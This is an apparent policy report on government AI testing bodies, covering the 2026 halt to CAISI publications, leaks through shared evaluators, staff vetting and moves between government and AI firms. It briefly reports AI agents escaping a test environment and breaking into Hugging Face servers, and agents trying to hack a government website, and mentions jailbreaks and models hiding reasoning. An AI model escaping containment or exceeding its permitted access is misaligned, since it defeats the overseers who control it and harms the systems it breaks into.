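Code names hide the identity of an unreleased model well at first, because outsiders can't run the tests on it. Once the model is released, competitors can try to match it to the published scores, but they can also test it themselves. A score could still reveal the model's identity before release if it is so high that only one or two companies could plausibly have achieved it.

### The June 2026 order to stop publishing

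On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order on classified testing, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, the pause was to last while officials implemented the order. CAISI would continue testing and share its findings within government.

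The reported reason was growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Neither that account nor *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) mentions developers' trade secrets as a reason. There was also a struggle over who should be in charge. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

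CAISI did publish once more six weeks later, when it released the joint report on Kimi K3. The administration may have made an exception for a Chinese model, or the instruction may have covered only American ones. The pause was supposed to end when officials finished the testing framework, which they did in August, but in November ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The administration has also declined to produce key documents about the framework, even after reaching an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto, 2026) reports that Cairncross is leaving his post. There is no sign yet that his departure will end the pause.

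Members of both parties objected. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He also supported the NSA's role and acknowledged the risk that adversaries could steal American technology. ABC News reported that other critics feared officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry.

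In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked why the White House had blocked CAISI's reports and removed two of its directors (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship, citing *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). The administration's own AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study censorship and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for censorship and requested answers by 1 September.

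The June instruction can't fully explain the missing censorship findings. CAISI included such findings in its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking but left them out of its DeepSeek V4 Pro report, which came out more than five weeks before the Journal's story. CAISI may have stopped running the tests, or it may have run them without publishing the results.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

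Keeping test results secret prevents the most misuse when the model is unreleased or restricted. If a report shows that such a model can attack company networks, spies and thieves could learn which company to target. The benefit is smaller for public models. Criminals could learn from the report on Kimi K3 that its safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting cyberattacks and that it had finished the simulated network attack once in ten tries. This might help them choose a tool, but they could also download several open-weight models and try them. Knowing a closed model's score doesn't help them get past its safeguards.

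Buyers lose more when the reports concern Chinese models, because their developers disclose little. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for only 31, and for only nine at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, but customers can't see those results.

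The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that ordinary evaluations might miss some differences in their behaviour and security. For a company that wants an AI agent to sort its customers' email, CAISI's finding that DeepSeek agents were 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions would matter more than almost any intelligence score. To find this out for itself, the company would have to design realistic attacks and run them on several models.

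Researchers lose the chance to check the government's methods. In May, CAISI promised a fuller explanation of its lag estimate and a detailed description of PortBench. Without these, critics can't tell whether the eight-month lag reflects DeepSeek's weaknesses or CAISI's choices of method. This may hurt the government too, because officials are less likely to hear about mistakes in an estimate that outsiders can't examine.

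Allied governments with their own testing institutes, such as Britain's, can still test the models and may receive American results privately. Smaller allies depend more on what the larger ones publish, so the American pause makes the British reports more important to them.

Those reports also limit what the pause can achieve. UK AISI published named results on GPT-6 Astra in September, so a Chinese official could read about that model's risks on a British government website. The US government can keep CAISI's findings secret, but it can't classify an ally's tests of models that American companies sell abroad.

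## What a single evaluator learns by testing every company's models

An evaluator that tests every company's models knows how rivals' unreleased models compare, even if it publishes nothing. No developer knows this, because developers can buy access to a competitor's model only once it is on sale, and until then they have only their own results. The evaluator can give every model the same tasks, tools and time limits. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that all five leading American developers have agreed to give CAISI early access, so it could in principle compare all their models. CAISI has published no comparison of unreleased models, but the method it used to rate 35 models in May would work for them too.

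### How harmless results add up to a secret

Suppose three fictional developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each submit an unreleased model. The evaluator gives the models the same 200 private hacking tasks it gave their predecessors six months earlier, then tries a numbered set of jailbreaks on each new model.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved by the new model | 62% | 60% | 45% |
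| Tasks solved by the previous model | 58% | 36% | 41% |
| Tokens used per solved task | 900,000 | 300,000 | 800,000 |
| Attempts in which jailbreak 7 works | 30% | 28% | 1% |

Someone who saw only Alder's column would learn little. The tasks are private, so 62 percent could be a good score or a poor one. The column also shows a small improvement over the last model, but customers will notice that soon after release. The token count is just as hard to interpret as the score without another model's count to compare it with.

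The full table is much more useful. With 200 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about seven points, so Alder and Birch are effectively tied. But Birch gained 24 points in six months and Alder gained 4. If both kept up that pace, Birch would be 18 points ahead in another six months. Birch's model also needs a third as many tokens, so if the two models cost about the same per token, Birch could charge far less.

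If Alder's managers had planned to sell their model as the best on the market, they might now cut its price or delay the launch. Birch's managers would learn that they could raise their price and still undercut Alder. A foreign intelligence service that could steal only one model would probably choose Birch's.

The jailbreak results are similar. Knowing that an unspecified attack sometimes works on Alder's model doesn't help an attacker much, since UK AISI has found weaknesses in every leading model it tested. The full row suggests that Alder and Birch have similar safeguards, so an attacker who gets past one company's safeguards has a good chance of getting past the other's. It also shows that Cedar has solved a problem its competitors haven't, which makes Cedar's safeguard documents worth stealing.

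The evaluator may also learn the order in which the three companies plan to launch. Even if nobody tells it the dates, it may be able to work out the order from when each company submits its model.

Most of this information loses its value once all three models are on sale, though comparisons of helpful-only versions stay valuable longer. It is unclear who could sue over a leak. American law can protect a compilation as a trade secret even if its parts are not secret, but none of the three developers compiled this one.

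### How knowledge spreads without anyone copying a file

Officials can pass on what they have learned without copying a file or meaning to break a promise. Much of what a tester learns is tacit knowledge, which people use in their work without writing it down.

An evaluator can spread one company's methods to another through advice. In 2025, UK AISI had details of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards and reported weaknesses to both companies. Suppose a tester with such access has seen one company, Cedar, stop a jailbreak by having a second model reread each suspicious conversation from the beginning. A competitor, Alder, then asks how to stop the same attack. Even general advice such as "look at the whole conversation" could save Alder weeks of work. This would make the public safer, but Cedar would lose part of its lead. The published accounts of the 2025 work describe no such exchange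 between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Tests can also reveal something about the model the evaluator used to develop them. Suppose the evaluator writes 500 tasks, tries them on Alder's model and keeps the 200 that the model solves only some of the time, because the others don't help measure progress. Birch later finds those 200 tasks in its server logs. If the biology tasks are much harder than the hacking tasks, Birch might guess that some other model is already very good at biology.

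Tuning tests on one model can also make the comparison unfair. An evaluator that spent weeks adapting its prompts and tools to Alder's model may get worse results from Birch's. The ranking would then partly reflect how well the evaluator knew each model.

An evaluator can also reveal one company's secrets through the questions it asks another. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival's model can recognise tests and hide its abilities. The evaluator then asks Birch detailed questions about that behaviour. If the evaluator were 80 percent likely to ask them after seeing the behaviour in the rival's model, and 20 percent likely otherwise, Birch should raise its estimate to 50 percent. The evaluator could avoid this by asking every developer the same questions from the start, but any follow-up questions about a new danger would still give a hint.

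Leaks through test design or questioning are still hypothetical in AI testing. The closest evidence comes from auditing and consulting, where firms often work for competing clients.

### What studies of auditors and consultants have found

Financial auditors see a company's costs, plans and forecasts, and a large accounting firm may audit several competitors. Some clients refuse to share an auditor with a competitor. In 1990, Ernst & Young dropped PepsiCo, apparently at the request of Coca-Cola, another of its clients.

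*Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners* (Kang, Lennox and Pandey, 2020) found that competitors were less likely to share an audit partner, the senior accountant who leads an audit, when they thought leaks would be more harmful. They were still willing to use the same audit office. Clients therefore seem to worry more about one person taking knowledge from job to job than about what colleagues might tell each other. Charnock and colleagues cite this research to support their warning about tacit knowledge. But it measures how companies behave when they fear leaks, and those fears could be exaggerated.

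*Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, a doctoral dissertation, looked for signs that information passes between companies that share an auditor. It found that these companies made more similar decisions about investment, research and advertising than companies with different auditors. Because similar companies might choose the same auditor, the dissertation also examined the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which broke the connection between its clients for reasons unrelated to their plans. The results suggested that the shared auditor had helped make their decisions alike. Competitors were most reluctant to share an auditor in certain concentrated industries, and secretive manufacturers were more reluctant than others. Frontier AI has few leading developers, and they guard their methods closely, so they have similar reasons to worry about sharing an evaluator.

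In *Do Shared Auditors Facilitate Follow-on Innovation?*, Tian, Yan and Zuo (2026) counted how often one company's patents cited the other's in 162,483 pairs of American public companies between 2000 and 2018. Companies that used the same local audit office cited each other 6.6 percent more. Andersen's collapse also forced some pairs of companies to share an audit office for the first time, and citations between them rose 6.0 percent compared with pairs that still had different offices. The increase came only after the new auditors had spent time with their clients. When both companies were innovation-intensive, the effect of sharing an office was 8.6 percent.

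Patents are public, so these results don't show that auditors revealed technical secrets. Tian and colleagues think the auditors helped clients recognise which published inventions were commercially valuable. An AI evaluator could help developers in a similar way. Researchers have published hundreds of ideas for stopping jailbreaks, and a tester who has seen three companies try them knows which are worth a developer's time. Pointing Alder to the right paper would reveal something about Cedar, even though the paper is public.

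The strongest sign that auditors carry commercially valuable knowledge comes from companies that hire a competitor's former auditor. *Do companies realize operational benefits from engaging a competitor's former auditor?* (Kleppe, 2025) found that these companies' operating performance improved significantly, through higher margins rather than higher revenue. That is what one would expect if the auditor knew how the competitor kept its costs down. An earlier version of the study, *Auditor Information Spillovers and Company Operating Performance* (Kleppe, 2020), found that these companies also paid the auditor a significant premium, which higher audit quality didn't seem to explain. But a company that changes its auditor may also be making other changes, and nobody observed what the auditors told their new clients.

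The evidence on consultants is weaker. Sarvary (1999), in *Knowledge Management and Competition in the Consulting Industry*, argued that because consultants learn directly from their clients, a firm's system for storing that knowledge brings increasing returns as the firm grows. But researchers who watched consulting projects and interviewed the people involved found less transfer than this suggests. *Rethinking the role of management consultants as disseminators of business knowledge* concludes that the usual picture of consultants spreading new management ideas is "at best, exaggerated". Clients often learned more about running projects than about the subject they had hired the consultants for, and much of the learning was unplanned.

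In *What Does Consulting Do?* (2025), Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer found that hiring a major consultancy in Belgium raised a client's labour productivity by an average of 3.6 percent over five years. They didn't measure how much of this came from knowledge about competitors. They also surveyed 37 current and former consultants, who said firms rarely turned clients away. Half named conflicts of interest as a common reason for doing so.

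We can't estimate from these percentages how much an AI evaluator would leak. Evaluators may see more technical detail than accountants do, and because there are so few developers, even a vague hint can reveal which company it is about. But a government evaluator earns no fees from the companies it tests, so it has less commercial reason to please one by sharing another's ideas.

### Why one store of results attracts spies

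A spy who broke into the evaluator could get the whole table on Alder, Birch and Cedar, along with details of any weaknesses the companies haven't fixed. Without the evaluator's records, the spy would have to break into all three companies, and might still end up with results from different tests that are hard to compare. The evaluator's records become more valuable with each new developer it tests, but not necessarily harder to steal.

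CAISI's budget is small, so it can spend far less than a frontier developer on protecting its records, though its parent department presumably provides some of its security.

Thieves have targeted comparable government records before. In January 2019, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged nine defendants over a scheme to steal unpublished earnings results from EDGAR, the system companies use to file their reports. According to the SEC, traders used the stolen information before at least 157 earnings announcements in 2016 and made at least $4.1 million. The results were about to become public anyway, much like a model's test scores just before its launch.

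The closest parallel is the European Medicines Agency, which was assessing competing Covid-19 vaccines when it disclosed a cyberattack in December 2020. BioNTech and Moderna both said the intruders had accessed documents about their vaccines. Some of the stolen documents later appeared online, and the agency said the intruders had altered some correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. Someone who stole AI test results could also alter them, for instance by changing a few scores to make a competitor's model look dangerous.

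Bank supervisors have had similar trouble. In April 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, disclosed that intruders had accessed emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition.

*CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that someone had breached an unclassified system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A person familiar with the matter said the disruption didn't affect classified systems. If that is right, the classified tests under Executive Order 14409 may be better protected than CAISI's unclassified ones.

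The intruder might even be an AI model. In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had accessed Census Bureau and SEC data and tried to hack an Education Department website. Both the Census Bureau and the SEC publish a great deal of data, so the agents may not have reached anything secret. Still, an evaluator that tests models' hacking skills has good reason to keep its archive off the network where it runs those tests.

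None of these incidents is known to have exposed AI test results, but they show that a government agency's promise of confidentiality doesn't guarantee that a company's information will be safe.

### The case for a single evaluator

The main reason to have one evaluator test every model is to make the results comparable. Different tests gave very different estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best American models. If a different body had tested each model, officials might not know whether a gap came from the models or the testers.

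A single evaluator can also find weaknesses that several companies' models share. When jailbreak 7 works on Alder's model, the evaluator can try it on Birch's the same day and warn both companies. Separate evaluators would first have to tell each other about the attack, which would create another chance for a leak. And if each company had to give its safeguard documents to five evaluators instead of one, the documents could leak from five organisations.

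Few people can judge both whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work and whether the test brought out the model's full ability. Splitting CAISI's small budget among several bodies could leave each without enough of these specialists.

Contact between experts can leak secrets, but audit research offers some evidence that it may also improve their work. *The opportunity for partner industry knowledge sharing within audit offices* found that companies had fewer restatements (corrections to published accounts) when partners in an audit office had more opportunity to share industry knowledge. Kang and colleagues found that when competitors weren't worried about leaks, sharing an audit partner could bring lower fees and fewer accounting errors.

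Investors may also see these benefits. George Mason University's *The 'Big Three' asset managers use auditor-sharing for portfolio management* (2026) describes research suggesting that large investors encourage companies they own to share auditors, partly because sharing can improve audits. But when a developer's method reaches a rival, an investor with shares in both companies loses less than the developer does.

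### The proposal for separate assessors

A single evaluator can also make mistakes that nobody else can catch. Brundage and colleagues want many private auditors to examine frontier developers, partly so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on governments' expertise and speed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a narrower proposal for the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. It objects that the director of the NSA helps set the standards for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet them, with no outside expert to check for errors.

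The federation, a policy research organisation, wants the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres do research for government sponsors under long-term agreements. The proposal names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess.

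Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. The federation accepts that another step would take time and money but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

The federation argues for more credible decisions and doesn't claim that its plan would reduce leaks. Whether it did would depend on how the centres divided the work. Suppose there are four developers and four centres, and a thief has a 2 percent chance per year of breaking into each organisation that holds results, independent of the others.

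| Who tests what | Chance of at least one break-in | What one break-in exposes |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator tests everything | 2% | The full comparison |
| Every centre tests every developer's models | 7.8% | The full comparison |
| Each centre tests one developer's models | 7.8% | One developer's results |
| Each centre tests every model in one domain | 7.8% | A comparison in one domain |

Having every centre test everything would help catch errors but make theft of the full comparison almost four times as likely. If each centre tested only one developer's models, the full comparison would be much harder to steal, but results from different testers would again be hard to compare. Dividing the work by domain looks like the best compromise. One centre could test every model's hacking skills and another every model's knowledge of biology, so scores within each domain would still be comparable.

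These figures leave out the agencies that would receive the centres' reports and make the final decision. If officials there put all the results into one file, a thief could get the full comparison by stealing it, however carefully the centres had divided the work.

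## Staff, security vetting and moves between government and AI companies

People who test AI models can take a developer's secrets with them without stealing any files, because they remember much of what they have seen. No employee of a government AI evaluator is publicly known to have leaked or stolen a developer's secrets, but employees of technology companies have done so several times, and courts have convicted a few of them. Governments vet testers mainly to keep out thieves and spies. Vetting does little to stop a tester from later joining an AI company and using what they learned in government, which is often legal and seems to be far more common than theft or spying.

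### Four ways information leaves with staff

| How information gets out | Example | Controls that help |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate theft | A tester copies an unreleased model's transcripts and sells them | Limits on who can open which files; blocks on copying; access logs; prosecution |
| Recruitment by a foreign service | An intelligence officer posing as a consultant pays a tester for "market research" | Vetting for debts and foreign ties; a duty to report approaches; limits on access |
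| Careless disclosure | A tester mentions a launch date to a friend at a conference | Training; clear markings on sensitive documents; review of talks and papers |
| Know-how taken lawfully to a new job | A former tester has seen three ways of blocking an attack and knows which is worth trying first | Keeping staff off some companies' tests; waiting periods; limits on the new role |

Recruitment often begins with a harmless request. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a paid talk at a university in Nanjing, then asked him for more sensitive material. The engineer began cooperating with the FBI, and in 2022 an American court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison. An AI tester could easily get a similar invitation, since researchers often give talks.

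The law treats know-how differently from secrets, but the boundary is hard to draw. A former tester who has become very good at finding jailbreaks is free to use that skill in a new job, but may be breaking the law by telling the new employer about a developer's unpublished training method, even from memory. Knowing that a certain approach failed at another company falls somewhere in between, and the tester may not remember where they learned it.

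Lawful moves to AI developers can matter more overall than theft, even if each theft does more damage, because they can be far more frequent. Suppose an evaluator has 100 technical staff, 20 leave each year, and five of those join AI developers. If each employee has a 1 in 2,000 chance of stealing something each year, the evaluator should expect one theft every 20 years. Over the same period, 100 people would take their know-how to developers.

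### How Britain vets its testers

British vetting has several levels, each with more checks than the one below. The UK government's guidance, *National security vetting*, describes what each level involves. The last column of this table shows how UK AISI uses the levels in its job notices.

| Level | Main checks | UK AISI posts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | Model transparency researcher |
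| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Also a security questionnaire, spent convictions and Security Service records | Preferred for the model transparency post |
| Security Check (SC) | Also credit and financial history | Security engineer; strategic awareness researcher |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Also a full review of finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees | Chemical and biological researcher |

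The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* notice, which closed in June 2026, required no check beyond the BPSS, a pre-employment check that isn't formally a security clearance. The job was on a team that studies whether models hide their reasoning, and it could involve some of the most valuable material developers provide. One possible project would use the institute's "unique access to reasoning traces from multiple labs", meaning their models' chains of thought.

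A month later, the institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* notice set a stricter requirement, making the appointment conditional on SC clearance. An undated notice for a *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* also requires SC clearance and a willingness to undergo DV. The chemical and biological post in the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* notice is open only to people who can meet the DV criteria, which largely restricts it to UK nationals.

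This pattern makes sense for protecting state secrets, since SC is meant for people who regularly handle SECRET material and DV for those who handle TOP SECRET material. A developer's training method could be worth billions without being a state secret, so a vetting system built around national security may require only light checks on the people who see it. The institute could still protect the method by limiting who can open the files, but the job notices don't describe such limits.

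Stricter vetting would also make hiring harder. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, and not all roles require vetting. The CTC and SC clearance levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and DV usually requires ten. If every tester needed SC, the institute couldn't normally hire an expert who had just moved to London from San Francisco.

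Contractors and secondees, who are on loan from another employer, may need clearance too. *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, another government guide, applies the same levels to people who work for industry partners and need sensitive information. The government must formally review an SC clearance after ten years, or after seven for contractors whose company lacks a Facility Security Clearance, an approval to hold classified material. Managers can order an earlier review. The institute was set up in 2023, so nobody who got SC clearance on joining it has yet reached the seven-year limit.

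### American clearances and conflict-of-interest rules

In the United States, a public-trust position is one in which misconduct could do serious harm even though the work involves no classified information. Investigators check such things as the applicant's criminal record, finances and past employment. An official needs a Confidential, Secret or Top Secret clearance to see classified material, as well as a work-related reason to see it. The government also runs automated checks on cleared staff between investigations, which can reveal a new arrest or large debt.

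NIST's *Careers at CAISI* page lists US citizenship as a requirement but doesn't specify a clearance level. Staff would need a clearance to join the classified tests under Executive Order 14409, but might not need one if they only run unclassified tests. Contractors who handle classified information go through the same clearance process as officials.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets American agencies borrow experts from universities and non-profits, but not from ordinary companies. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, defended such arrangements in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, noting that Trump had used them too. The experts' usual employers can keep paying them, which raises a question about loyalty. Federal conflict-of-interest law therefore covers these experts as well as permanent staff.

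Under that law, an official generally can't work on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse. Someone with $200,000 of Google shares would normally have to stay out of a test of a Google model, sell the shares or get a waiver. Up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares is exempt. The same restriction applies once an official starts negotiating for a job with a developer. Ethics rules also discourage officials from working on matters involving a former employer for a year after they leave, unless their agency authorises the work.

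American officials can usually join an AI company the day after they leave government. They can never represent the company to the government on a specific matter in which they played a substantial part, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. But these rules don't stop a former tester from advising colleagues inside the company. Officials who disclose trade secrets can face criminal penalties.

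British rules can go further. Civil servants must declare shareholdings that could create a conflict of interest. Many also need permission to take certain jobs for up to two years after leaving, and their department can make them wait before starting or bar them from some of the new employer's work. After a six-month wait, most launch dates they knew about would have passed and many safeguard weaknesses would have been fixed, but a training method can stay secret for years.

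Long waiting periods would make testing jobs harder to fill. Most offers for the model transparency post were between £65,000 and £145,000, while leading AI companies often pay much more. A researcher who takes a large pay cut to join the government may not also accept a year without work after leaving.

### What vetting can detect

Vetting can reveal debts, undisclosed foreign contacts, a criminal record or lies on an application. These may suggest that someone is dishonest, or that a foreign service could bribe or blackmail them. A candidate who hid an £80,000 debt, for example, may be more likely to steal secrets or be recruited by a foreign service.

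Security vetting can't predict everything a person will do years later. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance when he posted classified documents in online chat groups in 2022 and 2023. He wanted to impress his friends, and no foreign service had recruited him.

Careless disclosure is even harder to predict. An investigator might find that an applicant mishandled documents in a previous job, but most people who talk too much have no record of it. An evaluator can do more to prevent it by telling staff exactly what they may discuss and by checking their slides before a conference.

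Security vetting does almost nothing to stop staff from taking know-how to a new employer, because those who do so have usually done nothing wrong. An investigator who learned that a candidate was honest, had no debts and planned to join an AI company in two years would have no reason to refuse the clearance. The company would later want to hire the candidate for the same expertise that made them useful as a tester.

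The evaluator could instead limit how much each person learns. If a tester works only on Alder's model, they can't take Birch's methods to a new job. But that gives up much of the benefit of having one evaluator test every model.

### Moves in both directions

People have moved between AI developers and government testers in both the US and the UK. Paul Christiano led work on aligning models at OpenAI and is now head of AI safety at CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. UK AISI's model transparency notice lists former Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind employees among its technical staff. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the government. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, also came from OpenAI.

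Others have gone from government to industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, oversaw its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic before leaving in February 2025, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. She later joined Anthropic. Tomek Korbak was at UK AISI when he co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, and then moved to OpenAI. There is no public evidence that either took confidential information to their new employer.

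Testing staff also come from intelligence agencies and move to policy jobs. Transformer reported that UK AISI appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director in September 2025. According to Reuters, the three senior CAISI officials due to move to the White House would report to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Even if the three took no files, they would presumably bring what they know about developers' models.

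Job cuts can also spread know-how. In February 2025, Lawfare warned that planned dismissals of 497 probationary employees at NIST could leave the US institute short of expertise. Any testers who were dismissed could take their knowledge to a new employer, quite possibly an AI company.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the job of CAISI director almost as soon as he got it. Accounts differ on whether he had started the job and why he left.

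The Commerce Department told the conservative news site The Daily Signal that it had decided to "move in a different direction". Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still in the hiring process. The site later corrected its story, which had described Burns as leaving CAISI.

The Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

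The accounts agree that the administration chose Burns, then replaced him within days. The Commerce Department's statement gives no reason for the change, so it doesn't contradict the Post's explanation. No account accuses Burns of leaking anything.

A tester's loyalty to a former employer is a reasonable concern. Someone who recently left Anthropic might judge its models too kindly, or let slip something about a competitor's model to a friend who still works there. As director, Burns could have seen results from all five leading American developers. Even if he had done nothing wrong, OpenAI and Google might have been less willing to share documents with CAISI.

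But the government could have dealt with much of this by having someone else oversee Anthropic's tests for a year and requiring Burns to sell any shares he held. A general ban on people from AI companies would be much more damaging, since few others have trained or tested a frontier model, and it would also have ruled out Christiano. The administration doesn't appear to apply such a ban, and the explanations for Burns's removal don't mention his time at OpenAI. A dispute with one company is therefore a more plausible reason for his removal than a rule about divided loyalty.

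Even temporary exclusions can leave a small evaluator short of qualified staff. Suppose five people at CAISI can judge whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and three of them recently left the company that made the model. Keeping those three off the test leaves two people to do the work and check each other's conclusions.

Fall, the replacement, came from the research non-profit MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, but Khanna's August letter from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP cited reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and his predecessor. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. CAISI therefore had three leaders in about three months, and each change could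 add another person who knows developers' secrets.

Bill text from House Science Committee Republicans (2026) would require the Commerce Department to appoint a suitably experienced director within three months of the bill becoming law. That might help fill the vacancy, but it wouldn't settle whether experience at a developer should count for or against a candidate. Staff shortages may also last for a while, as none of CAISI's six teams was hiring when NIST updated the center's careers page in September.

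### Known leaks and thefts

No government AI evaluator is known to have leaked information, but this is only mildly reassuring. UK AISI and CAISI's predecessor both date from 2023, and relatively few people have worked at either. An agency that discovered a leak might keep it quiet, and so might the developer. Know-how that moves to another company usually leaves no evidence.

The clearest case of AI trade secret theft involved a developer's own employee. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. According to prosecutors, he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. He copied text into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a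 personal account.

Ding was secretly working with Chinese technology companies at the time and founded one himself. Prosecutors also said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make him appear to be at work while he was in China. Google discovered most of the uploads only after he resigned, months after he made them. A background check before hiring wouldn't have caught a scheme he began years into the job, but closer monitoring of uploads might have.

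Two earlier cases involved self-driving cars, which also rely on AI:

- **Anthony Levandowski** downloaded thousands of files from Google before leaving to found a company that Uber bought. He pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one document and got 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served the sentence.
- **Xiaolang Zhang**, a former Apple engineer, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets from the company's car project. He had planned to join a Chinese electric car maker.

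All three men copied files, which left evidence for investigators to find. Prosecutors would struggle to bring a case against an engineer who only remembered which experiments had failed. Court records therefore contain more evidence of theft than of the know-how companies gain from hiring each other's staff.

Ding also had more to steal than most testers would, because he worked on the systems Google uses to train and run models. An evaluator mostly sees what a finished model can do.

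Many allegations never reach a criminal court. When Barret Zoph left the AI company Thinking Machines in January 2026 and returned to OpenAI, sources close to Thinking Machines alleged to Wired that he had shared confidential information with competitors. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Is Tearing Apart His Former Colleague's Startup* reports that OpenAI's Fidji Simo told staff the company didn't share those concerns, but the public has no way to tell who was right.

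### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed that it can be hard to agree on what counts as a leak when outside evaluators are involved. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered early reports that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

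OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. But it didn't say publicly what each had shared, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job and he got no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before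 sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

The three also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals would discourage staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Without seeing the messages and the policies, outsiders can't tell whether the researchers broke a clear rule or did what their jobs required.

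OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information. The blog post *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* discusses Aschenbrenner's account. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers, and that the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him, because of a separate memo he had written about security.

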